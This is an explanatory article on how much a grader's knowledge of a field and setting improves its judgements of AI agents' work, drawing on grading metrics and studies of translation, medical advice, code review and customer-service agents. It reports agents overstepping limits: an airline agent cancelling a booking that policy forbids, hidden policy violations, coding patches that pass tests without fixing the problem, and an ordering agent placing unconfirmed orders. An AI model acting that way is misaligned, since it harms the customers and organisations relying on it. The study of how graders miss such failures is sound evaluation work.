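# How what a grader knows affects the accuracy of its judgements of AI work

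## What a grader of AI work can know, and how its accuracy is measured

Companies that use AI systems rely on people, and increasingly on other AI systems, to judge the output. Some of these graders have read only the finished answer, while others also know the documents behind it, the organisation's rules and the contents of its databases. Researchers disagree about how much this extra knowledge improves a grader's judgements. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools that can change things. The disagreement matters especially for them because an agent can write a good message and still have done the wrong thing.

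### One cancelled booking

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several ways of scoring the same agent runs. In one case, a customer played by a language model asks a simulated airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse. Instead, it calls its cancellation tool, the database records the change, and the conversation ends smoothly and politely.

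The rules come from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a suite of simulated customer-service tasks. If the passenger has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel only if at least one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The policy also states that the cancellation tool does not check any of these rules. In Im's case the conversation never established any of the four conditions, and the tool cancelled the booking anyway.

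Someone who reads only the agent's last message will find nothing to object to. They can see only that the customer wanted something and that the agent replied courteously.

With the transcript (the record of the agent's messages and tool calls), the stranger can also see the call to the cancellation tool and any record the agent looked up first. The stranger could check whether the agent asked why the customer wanted to cancel, but someone who doesn't know that the reason matters is unlikely to notice that the question is missing.

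A grader who knows the policy checks the same transcript against the four conditions and finds that the agent established none of them. The grader can therefore fault the agent's procedure, but may still be unable to tell whether this booking was eligible. Eligibility depends on when the customer booked, in which cabin and with what insurance. Those facts are in the reservation record, and the transcript does not include them if the agent never opened it.

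Someone with access to the database can find them and confirm that the cancellation went through. Anthropic's guide to testing such systems, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, shows why this access is useful with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the test is whether the database contains a reservation. In the cancellation case, though, the database alone doesn't reveal the error, because it shows a cancelled booking, which is what the customer asked for. A grader needs both the rule and the record to see that the agent should have refused.

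A check of the final database also misses policy violations that happen to produce the right result. If an agent cancels without checking whether the customer qualifies, and the customer does, the database is still correct. A 2026 study by Rabinovich and colleagues, cited by Im, found hidden policy violations in 8 to 17% of the agents' database-changing calls on the airline tasks, even where the final state was right.

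### Five things a grader may have

Domain expertise is general knowledge of a field, such as ticketing, dietetics or accounting. Someone who had worked at another airline's ticket desk would rightly suspect that cheap fares carry restrictions, but she would not know this airline's restrictions, some of which are unusual. For example, a passenger in basic economy cannot change flights but can change cabin. Her experience might mislead her if she assumed that her old employer's rules applied.

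Source material means the documents or instructions that a particular output had to respect. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which no agent changes anything. A user asked what it typically costs to build a second storey onto a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A language model that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs, which is understandable, since the reply is fluent and declines to guess. When the same model also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Without the passages, a builder would have done little better, because the reply was a claim about what they contained and could only be checked by reading them.

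Operational context is knowledge of the particular setting: its rules and history, the present state of its systems, its users, and how things usually go wrong there. It includes the reservation record and the fact that the airline's tool will cancel a booking whether or not the rules permit it. A grader used to software that blocks forbidden actions would otherwise take the tool's success message as evidence that the cancellation was allowed.

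Source material and operational context can overlap. The airline's written policy is source material for the agent that had to follow it, and it is also part of what an employee knows about how the airline works. The two differ when an organisation has never written its rules down, or when its staff apply them differently from the text.

A reference answer is an answer that the makers of a test treat as correct and give to the grader for comparison. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the simulated airline as including both requests that the agent must carry out and requests that it must refuse. Each task comes with a list of correct actions, and for the forbidden cancellation the list contains no change to the database. A grader can therefore fail the agent with a few lines of code and no knowledge of airlines. Deployed services seldom have reference answers, and a reference answer can be too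 narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy on a flight-booking task from this suite. The model failed the test as written, although its solution served the user better.

The last of the five is knowledge of the later outcome, such as a complaint, a reversed refund or an auditor's finding some months on. (Anthropic's guide uses "outcome" differently, to mean the state of the system when the run ends.) Later events can expose a failure that every earlier grader missed, but this evidence arrives late and is incomplete. For example, a wrongly cancelled booking may please the customer and lose the airline a little money, and perhaps nobody ever traces the loss.

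Being expert is therefore different from being informed, though people often treat the two as going together. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a tutorial for web developers, recommends thirty good labels from a specialist over three hundred from non-specialists, and suggests in-house designers for questions of brand style. These designers know both design and the company, so if their labels turn out better, the comparison doesn't show which kind of knowledge is responsible.

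The two human annotators in Im's study, by contrast, each had a packet with the policy, the transcript, the tool calls and their results. They were therefore well informed about each case, though neither Im nor the other annotator, a product manager for AI services, was an airline specialist. A developer can give a model similar information in a few seconds by pasting the policy, the transcript and the reservation record into its prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether the model then uses it.

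### Judges and rubrics

A grader is any person or program that judges an AI output. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and humans. A model grader is usually called an LLM judge, meaning a large language model prompted to grade another system's output. A context-free judge sees the output, and perhaps the request, but not the source material or the operational context. The model that approved the reply about the second storey was a context-free judge.

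Many judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a common form in which the judge marks each criterion separately as met or unmet. A rubric can give a grader knowledge it lacks, but only the knowledge that the rubric's writer thought to include. Anthropic's sample rubric for an agent that handles refunds has criteria for whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The agent that cancelled the booking could do well on empathy and clarity. The sample also has a separate check, in code, that the refund does not exceed $100, and whoever wrote that check had to know the limit.

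### Counting a grader's mistakes

Suppose for the moment that someone has the true verdict on every output. A grader can then make two sorts of mistake. A false pass is a bad output that it accepts, and a false fail is a good output that it rejects. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it leaves unflagged. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two:

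balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

A grader that decides by coin toss scores about 0.5. A grader that passes everything also scores 0.5, because its recall is 0 and its specificity is 1.

These definitions treat a failure as the thing to detect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead treats a correct response as the thing to detect, so its "sensitivity" is the specificity defined above. Error rates can also differ in their denominators. Im divides false passes by all episodes, so a judge that misses all ten failures among a hundred outputs has a false-pass rate of 10%. Dividing by the number of failures gives 100%.

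Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, misleads when failures are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless outputs. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because most of the outputs are harmless, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75, because that measure gives violations and harmless outputs equal weight.

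Their case for balanced accuracy rests on a short derivation. Let x be the true failure rate of some AI system. The judge flags a share of the real failures equal to its recall, plus a share of the good outputs equal to 1 − specificity, so the failure rate that it reports is

recall × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

When a judge grades two systems, the gap between their reported failure rates equals the gap between their true failure rates multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1). This factor is called Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Judge A has a J of 0.61, so it shrinks a true gap of ten percentage points to about six. A judge that passes everything has a J of 0, so it reports the same failure rate for every system.

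This argument is strong if the aim is to compare systems. It is weaker if the aim is to stop individual bad outputs, because balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally and the user may care more about one of them. Judge B misses 16 more violations than Judge A but raises 64 fewer false alarms, so a team with few reviewers might reasonably prefer it. Chrome for Developers advises developers to consider which mistake does more harm. Its tutorial aims to catch every toxic slogan, even if some acceptable ones are wrongly failed.

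### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Often nobody has the true verdicts, and researchers compare the judge with a human expert instead. The simplest figure is the share of outputs on which the two agree. Cohen's kappa corrects that figure for the agreement that one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned its verdicts at random. The numerator of kappa is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, is the value the numerator would have if the graders agreed perfectly. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

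If an expert fails 10 of 100 outputs and an LLM judge passes all 100, they agree on the 90 that the expert passed, so observed agreement is 0.90. The expert passes 90% of outputs and the judge passes 100%, so the probability that both would pass an output by chance is 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90, and the probability that both would fail it is 0.10 × 0 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore also 0.90, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. If the expert is right, the judge's recall for faulty outputs is also 0, because it passed all 10 of them.

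The table sets this judge beside three other invented ones, again on the assumption that the expert is right.

| Judge | Failures caught | Good outputs wrongly failed | Agreement | Kappa | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Somewhat strict | 8 of 10 | 6 of 90 | 92% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
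| Somewhat lenient | 8 of 14 | 2 of 86 | 92% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Good, but failures are rare | 9 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 95% | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The useless judge and the somewhat strict one have similar raw agreement but clearly different kappas. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 evaluation of 21 LLM judges, found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations. On that benchmark, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

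Kappa can also mislead. The strict judge misses a fifth of the failures and the lenient judge misses nearly half, yet their kappas are identical. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the formula, which gives the same result if the numbers of false passes and false fails are swapped, and they recommend publishing the full table of counts. Kappa can also be low for a relatively accurate judge when failures are rare. The judge in the bottom row has the best balanced accuracy of the four but a kappa of only 0.25. And because kappa measures agreement, two graders who lack the same piece of information can score well on it and both be wrong.

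A grader that lacks information may also abstain. Some developers let the grader return "cannot assess", which is the right answer when it is asked about compliance with a policy it has never seen. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways of scoring such answers: drop them, count them as "unmet", or keep them as a third category. Dropping them can make an uninformed grader look more accurate than it is, because the score leaves out the cases it lacked the information to assess. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask for the abstention rate alongside any score.

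### Two ways to test what knowledge does

One way to find out whether knowledge helps is to have different kinds of grader, such as specialists, lay annotators and an LLM judge, assess the same outputs. This comparison is realistic because organisations actually have to choose among these graders. But the graders differ in many ways at once. A dietitian and a hired annotator differ in training, and probably also in pay, patience, the time they spend on each item and what they consider a serious error. If the dietitian catches more errors, her knowledge of nutrition is only one possible explanation.

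The alternative is to vary what a single grader sees. Kumar and colleagues gave the same judge the same prompt, with and without the source material, and scored the judge the same way each time. Im did this with the airline's policy document. Any systematic difference in the verdicts then comes from the added text. Models suit this design well because each call can start afresh, whereas a person who has read the policy can't forget it on demand.

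The experiment measures only how a document in the prompt affects a particular model's judgements. It can't test knowledge that doesn't fit in a prompt, such as what someone learns from ten years at a ticket desk. The result also depends on what the experimenter withholds. On some of Kumar and colleagues' datasets the uninformed judge saw the question along with the answer, but on others it did not see the task at all, a much harsher handicap than most deployed judges face.

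Either design can yield a knowledge gradient, which is the change in accuracy across graders ranked by how much they know about the task. Researchers disagree about how steep it is. Some hold that grading needs people who know the field and the setting, because serious failures can be invisible in a well-written answer. Others hold that a capable model with a good rubric grades about as well as an expert, at a much lower cost. A third view, which is awkward for both camps, is that graders often don't use the extra information they are given, so a judge may receive the whole policy and still pass the forbidden cancellation.

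## The case for graders who know the field and the setting

The case for informed graders begins with the faults that can't be found from the output alone. Some faults can be, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a reply in the wrong language, but many others show only when the output is compared with something outside it. The cancelled booking was wrong because of the airline's policy. The reply about the second storey was wrong because one of the retrieved passages gave a price, and the same reply would have been correct if none of them had.

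In its purest form this is a point about arithmetic. Suppose that a certain kind of failure leaves no trace in what the grader sees, so that the bad outputs look just like the good ones. If the grader flags a share f of the bad ones, it will on average flag the same share of the good ones. Its recall is then f and its specificity is 1 − f, so

balanced accuracy = (f + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.5

whatever f is. A stricter rubric only raises f. A cleverer model does no better than a dull one, because it has nothing to reason from.

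Real failures are rarely so well hidden. An invented figure may look too round, and a model that has read a hundred airline policies can guess that a cheap ticket carries restrictions. Someone can also paste the missing document into the prompt. The argument therefore needs two further empirical claims. The first is that failures of this kind make up a large part of the failures that matter. The second is that people who know the field or the setting know which facts to check, and so find things that a stranger would miss even with the same pages open.

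### Translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem early. In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) had scored sentences one at a time, and their scores for the human and machine translations did not differ significantly.

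Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators the same translations either as isolated sentences or as whole articles. The translators compared a human version with a machine version, without being told which was which, and chose the one that better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. On isolated sentences, they chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, with the rest ties, a difference that could easily be chance. On whole articles, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%, a statistically significant difference.

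One of the articles, six sentences long, was about a new app. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only the sentence with "WeChat Move" has no reason to object to the name.

These raters were experts in both conditions. When judging meaning, they could not tell the two translations apart until they also had the document, so the result is evidence for the value of source material more than of expertise. The size of the effect is probably also partly due to the machine translation of the time. The Microsoft system translated each sentence separately, which produces errors that become visible when raters read the whole article.

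Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of expertise separately in a follow-up study, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese ranked translations of the same 299 sentences. The professionals ranked the human version clearly above the best machine version. The researchers ranked it slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This evidence is weak because, with only five raters, one lenient researcher could account for much of the gap between the groups.

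*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) is a far larger study. Crowd workers and professional translators each scored ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs, some by people and some by machines, on a scale from 0 to 6. Everyone could scroll through the whole document, so both groups had the same source material. The table gives the human translations and, for each language pair, the machine systems that either group scored highest.

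| Translation | Crowd workers' score (rank of 10) | Professionals' score (rank of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, human B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) |
| English–German, human A | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) |
| English–German, human paraphrase | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) |
| English–German, best machine | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) |
| Chinese–English, human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) |
| Chinese–English, human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) |
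| Chinese–English, crowd's favourite machine | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) |
| Chinese–English, professionals' favourite machine | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowd workers did not, and in Chinese–English they ranked a machine translation first. The crowd workers also barely distinguished between the translations. Their English–German scores span about half a point, while the professionals' span nearly two. For the paraphrase, linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers mark such work down because they prefer literal versions that are easy to check word by word.

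Professionals may favour their colleagues' style, but they were responding at least partly to errors they could point to. Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professionals, who did not know which texts came from machines, mark each error and its severity. Machine translations received about four times as many penalty points for mistranslation as human translations in English–German, and nearly twice as many in Chinese–English.

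Earlier studies had found crowd workers adequate for grading machine translation, but those studies used the cruder systems of 2012 and before. Anyone can spot a garbled translation. As the systems improved, more of the remaining errors were in sentences that read well, and the lay raters' scores stopped reflecting them. If the same holds for other AI work, a grader's knowledge matters more as the output improves.

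### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

A translator can check a translation against the source text, but advice on diet or mental health often comes with no such document, so the grader must already know what good advice looks like.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 requests about diet, on topics such as food allergies and diets for a particular disease, and 25 about mental health, on topics such as anxiety and depression. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, answered every request. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then compared the pairs of answers in their own field, chose the better answer in each pair and explained why. GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, did the same.

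When the prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field, it agreed with the experts' overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Without that instruction, the figures were 64% and 60%.

Two graders tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs. The dietitians agreed with each other only 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, so the judge had little room to score higher. GPT-4 agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with each other, by seven or eight percentage points with the expert persona and eleven or twelve without it. The sample is also so small that one request out of 25 accounts for four points, the entire gain from the persona.

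Szymanski and colleagues also recruited ten lay people for each field and asked them which answer was better overall. GPT-4 without the persona agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, more often than the experts agreed among themselves. The researchers guess that developers tune these models largely on the preferences of lay users. If they are right, an LLM judge may reproduce a lay reader's verdict on specialist advice, including the lay reader's mistakes.

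In their written explanations, the experts raised problems that GPT-4 often missed. One dietitian objected to a claim that carbohydrates alone raise a health risk. A psychologist called one answer "Like harmful, bad" because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations tended to repeat details from the answers, and it treated longer answers as clearer. The experts more often preferred short answers, and one psychologist pointed out that too much information could worry a reader who might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. On questions of clarity in mental health, the expert persona lowered agreement from 70% to 40%.

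There was common ground too. Both the experts and the judge favoured answers that sent people to a professional.

Some of these disagreements clearly support using expert graders, because spotting a false statement about carbohydrates takes knowledge of nutrition. Others support it less clearly because they reflect professional norms, such as preferring short answers for anxious readers, which a dietitian or psychologist could put into a rubric in one sentence. Szymanski and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap each kind accounts for. When they asked separately about accuracy, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time but with the dietitians only 56%, or 67% with the persona. Each figure is based on roughly ten requests.

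These results only measure how much graders agree. Nobody established which answer was better, so the study shows that experts and GPT-4 grade differently, but we have to assume that the experts grade better. GPT-4 is also a 2023 model, well behind the judges developers use now.

### Wrong diagnoses

A skin-disease experiment by researchers at MIT, Columbia and elsewhere avoids that assumption, because the correct diagnoses were known. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use diagnoses from an AI that is sometimes wrong. *Nature Medicine* published a version in August 2026. The participants gave their own diagnoses and never formally graded the AI, but anyone deciding whether to adopt an AI's answer is implicitly grading it.

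The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, both with and without the AI's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that, for each person, the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

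Help from the AI raised the lay participants' accuracy from 70% to 76%. Written explanations had the largest effects in both directions, raising accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for the prediction alone. Since the losses were larger than the gains, accuracy rose overall only because the AI was usually right. These figures imply that, if the two effects stayed the same size, written explanations would start to lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

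The clinicians were 153 primary care physicians. Wrong advice from the AI hardly changed their accuracy, and right advice helped them a great deal. In Zewe's article for MIT News, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

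This is a plausible account of how expertise protects a grader, but the numbers support it less than the article suggests. The physicians had a much harder task, because they had to name the disease, with dozens of conditions possible. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician is misled into replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis. Wrong advice did no measurable harm, but that does not show that the physicians recognised it as wrong.

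Because the two tasks were not comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and a larger share of them counted as "deferential", meaning they got cases right only when the AI did. This is the study's best evidence that experience matters, but that definition also fits a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the diseases the AI got wrong.

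Expertise also helped less when physicians saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Among those who got written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share who deferred to it by 19 percentage points. An expert grader who reads an agent's account of its work before looking at the work itself may lose some of the advantage of her expertise.

### What a project's maintainers turn down

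In software, much of what a reviewer knows is operational context. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge each pull request, a proposed change to the code, into the project. They know the house style, what other code depends on the part being changed, and which shortcuts have caused trouble before, whereas automated tests check only what their writer thought to test.

METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, first compared the two kinds of verdict in a small study. In its *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation,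 three had formatting problems, and one did not work properly. The staff estimated that fixing each of these four would take 26 minutes on average, for tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark's automated grader runs tests on each solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. They did not know whether a person or a machine had written the code.

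Maintainers can be picky or inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that these projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To compare models with this human baseline, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests, even allowing for noise. The adjustment assumes that they reject a sound AI patch about as often as a sound human one. How far their verdicts should be the standard is a separate question.

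Some rejections were for code quality, because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. In other cases, the change broke something elsewhere in the project or passed the tests without solving the problem. Anyone who programs can see that code is verbose, but it takes some knowledge of the project to see that a change in one file will break another.

METR interprets the gap cautiously. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, on old issues whose real solutions they might have recognised. To try to be fair to the agents, METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests. The study covers a single benchmark, with agents that are now more than a year old. Code quality was the main improvement from Claude Opus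 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model tested, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

A larger problem with using this as evidence for operational context is that a maintainer differs from a test suite in far more than knowledge of the project. The tests check behaviour, while the maintainer reads the code. To isolate the effect of the maintainer's knowledge, someone would have to give the same pull requests to a competent programmer from outside the project. The August 2025 study comes closest, since METR's staff were outsiders to the two projects. They found plenty to reject, but no maintainer graded those 15 pull requests, so we can't tell whether the staff found the right faults.

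*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compares models with human reviewers more directly. Kumar gave eight leading models 350 pull requests and measured what share of the issues raised by the original human reviewers each model also found. When shown only the changed lines, the models found between 15% and 31%. This fits the idea that reviewers draw on knowledge of the project, though a model may also miss an issue because it reviews badly or fails to recognise that anyone would object.

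For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected 9,799 pull requests by coding agents that had drawn human comments on popular open-source projects. Maintainers had merged 63% of them in their daily work. This rate is not comparable with METR's figures, because people here could ask for revisions or repair the code themselves, as they visibly did in 56 of the 364 merged cases that the researchers read closely.

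The researchers also read 353 rejections. Only 36% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a comment that the code didn't work. Another 31% were for workflow reasons: the change duplicated someone else's, a later one had replaced it, or the discussion had gone quiet. The remaining third had no visible reason. The duplicates partly support the case for insiders, because the code may be flawless and only someone who knows what else is in the queue can tell that it is useless. But anyone who counts them as evidence of bad code will misjudge the agent. METR partly avoided this problem by asking its maintainers for their reasons.

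Graders who know a project are not necessarily strict. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 73.5% of the AI agents' refactoring work, which reorganises code without altering what it does. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and bad style, though they often removed old ones too. Some introduced warnings from Bandit, which looks for security weaknesses, and were merged without any visible discussion of security. A warning is not always a real defect, and the maintainers may have seen some of these and not minded. Still, the two programs, which use no knowledge of the project, flagged points that the maintainers had let through, or at least had not discussed.

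### An ordering agent and its release gate

Most deployed agents serve customers, and the context needed to grade them is often the earlier part of the conversation. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and answers questions, and it is supposed to place an order only after the customer has clearly confirmed it.

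The company tests the agent on simulated conversations of five to nine customer turns. An LLM judge scores each one as pass or fail on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. The judge can also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate passes or fails the whole conversation. For comparison, a human analyst read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls.

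In one batch, the analyst found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two (22%), though with only nine cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In another batch of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 defects and the gate had flagged nothing, which leaves no basis for estimating the true failure rate.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted typical defects by how much of the conversation a grader must see to recognise them, and rated how well the automated system caught each kind.

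| Defect | What a grader needs to see | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn, plus the cart data | Low |
| Item in the cart that the customer did not add | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without clear confirmation, or a clear confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent stuck in a handover after the customer says "never mind" | Whole session | Almost none |
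| Agent loses track of which proposal the customer is confirming | Whole session | Almost none |

The pattern is what we would expect if the argument for informed graders is right. In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, says they just remembered they have a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether the agent's next message is acceptable depends on whether the cart contains milk. In another, the customer asks the price of a flat white, how much caffeine it has, and whether it is stronger than a latte, then says to confirm the order. The final reply may be polite even though the agent has lost the order it was meant to confirm.

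But the judge noticed more problems than these results suggest. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote bug notes on 125, and 114 of those described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart, which are among the defects the whole system was worst at catching. The rubric had no category for these problems, and in 113 of the 114 cases the judge marked the conversation down for brand voice, the loosest of the rubric's three headings. The rubric also had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that human review found across the project.

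Even a correctly labelled note would have changed nothing, because nobody had connected the gate to the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not answer, or broke one of a few fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had returned no response. The 0 out of 23 is therefore a result of how the gate was set up, and provides almost no evidence about what an LLM judge can detect in a transcript.

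The judge's accuracy is unclear because Zhang and colleagues sorted its notes by keyword and did not check them against the defects that people had confirmed. A judge that flags a possible bug in 57% of conversations may have excellent recall, or it may raise many false alarms. Without knowing its specificity, we cannot tell whether the human analyst had knowledge that the judge lacked or was simply free to write down whatever was wrong.

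The study also covers only one product and one client, its authors work for the company that built the system, and the count of 23 defects rests mainly on a single analyst. The simulated conversations deliberately include many awkward situations, so conversations with ordinary customers would probably contain a larger share of the simple faults that the judge handles best. Human reviewers also missed defects when they had the whole conversation to read. When two people independently labelled another 80 conversations, one found 15 defective and the other 9, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked.

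Zhang and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment to distinguish between the explanations. They would add the missing categories to the rubric, have the judge grade a human-labelled batch again, and count how many more defects it catches. They expect better labels but little improvement on defects that span several turns, unless the judge also sees how the cart and the open proposal change from one turn to the next.

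## The case that models with good rubrics grade as well as experts

Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that adds the missing categories to the judge's rubric. It would test the broader idea that a model can grade without an expert's knowledge if an expert writes down what to look for.

People who hold this view point out that experts often disagree. The dietitians and psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study agreed with each other on only about three-quarters of comparisons. No grader can agree with both experts when they disagree, so the fair test, they argue, is whether the model agrees with an expert as often as a second expert does. If it does, a developer who would have hired the second expert has little reason to refuse the model, which costs far less and applies the same rubric consistently across thousands of outputs.

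*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that well-prompted judges in subjective domains are "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling", the level at which human raters agree with each other. The review's leading example is a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than individual raters did.

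Some critics accept the standard and object only to how researchers apply it. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge's agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how closely a human would agree with the rest of the panel. They hold out one human rater and compare the judge with that person. They do this separately for items on which people largely agree and items on which they split, because an average over both can hide a judge's failures where people largely agree.

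### How an expert's knowledge becomes a score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach on a large scale. Researchers at the data company Scale AI recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks inspired by their own work, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria.

The expert first writes the question and then the criteria for a good answer. Each criterion must cover a single point that a reader can mark as true or false, and must contain all the information needed to mark it. The expert then rates each criterion on a six-step scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental" and gives it a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things that a good answer would not contain. A second expert reviews and edits the work.

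An LLM judge then reads an answer and marks each criterion as present or absent. The answer's score is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria present) / (sum of all the positive weights)

In one published task, a man in New Hampshire used his phone to film a police officer who had searched his house without a warrant. The officer arrested him in his driveway, and he was indicted for wiretapping because the video had sound. His lawyer asks for the best defence before trial. The rubric has more than twenty criteria. The table shows five, with marks for an invented answer.

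| Criterion | Weight | Present? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* as the prevailing federal law in the region | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Argues that the indictment is insufficient if it does not allege a knowing state of mind | +9 | No | 0 |
| Infers that people can often see or overhear what happens in a driveway | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 | No | 0 |
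| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The rubric classes the mention of *State v. Gerring* as "detrimental", which ranges from −4 to −7. The −5 used here is an illustrative value within that range. On these five criteria, the answer scores (10 + 7 − 5) / (10 + 9 + 7 + 3) = 12/29, or about 0.41.

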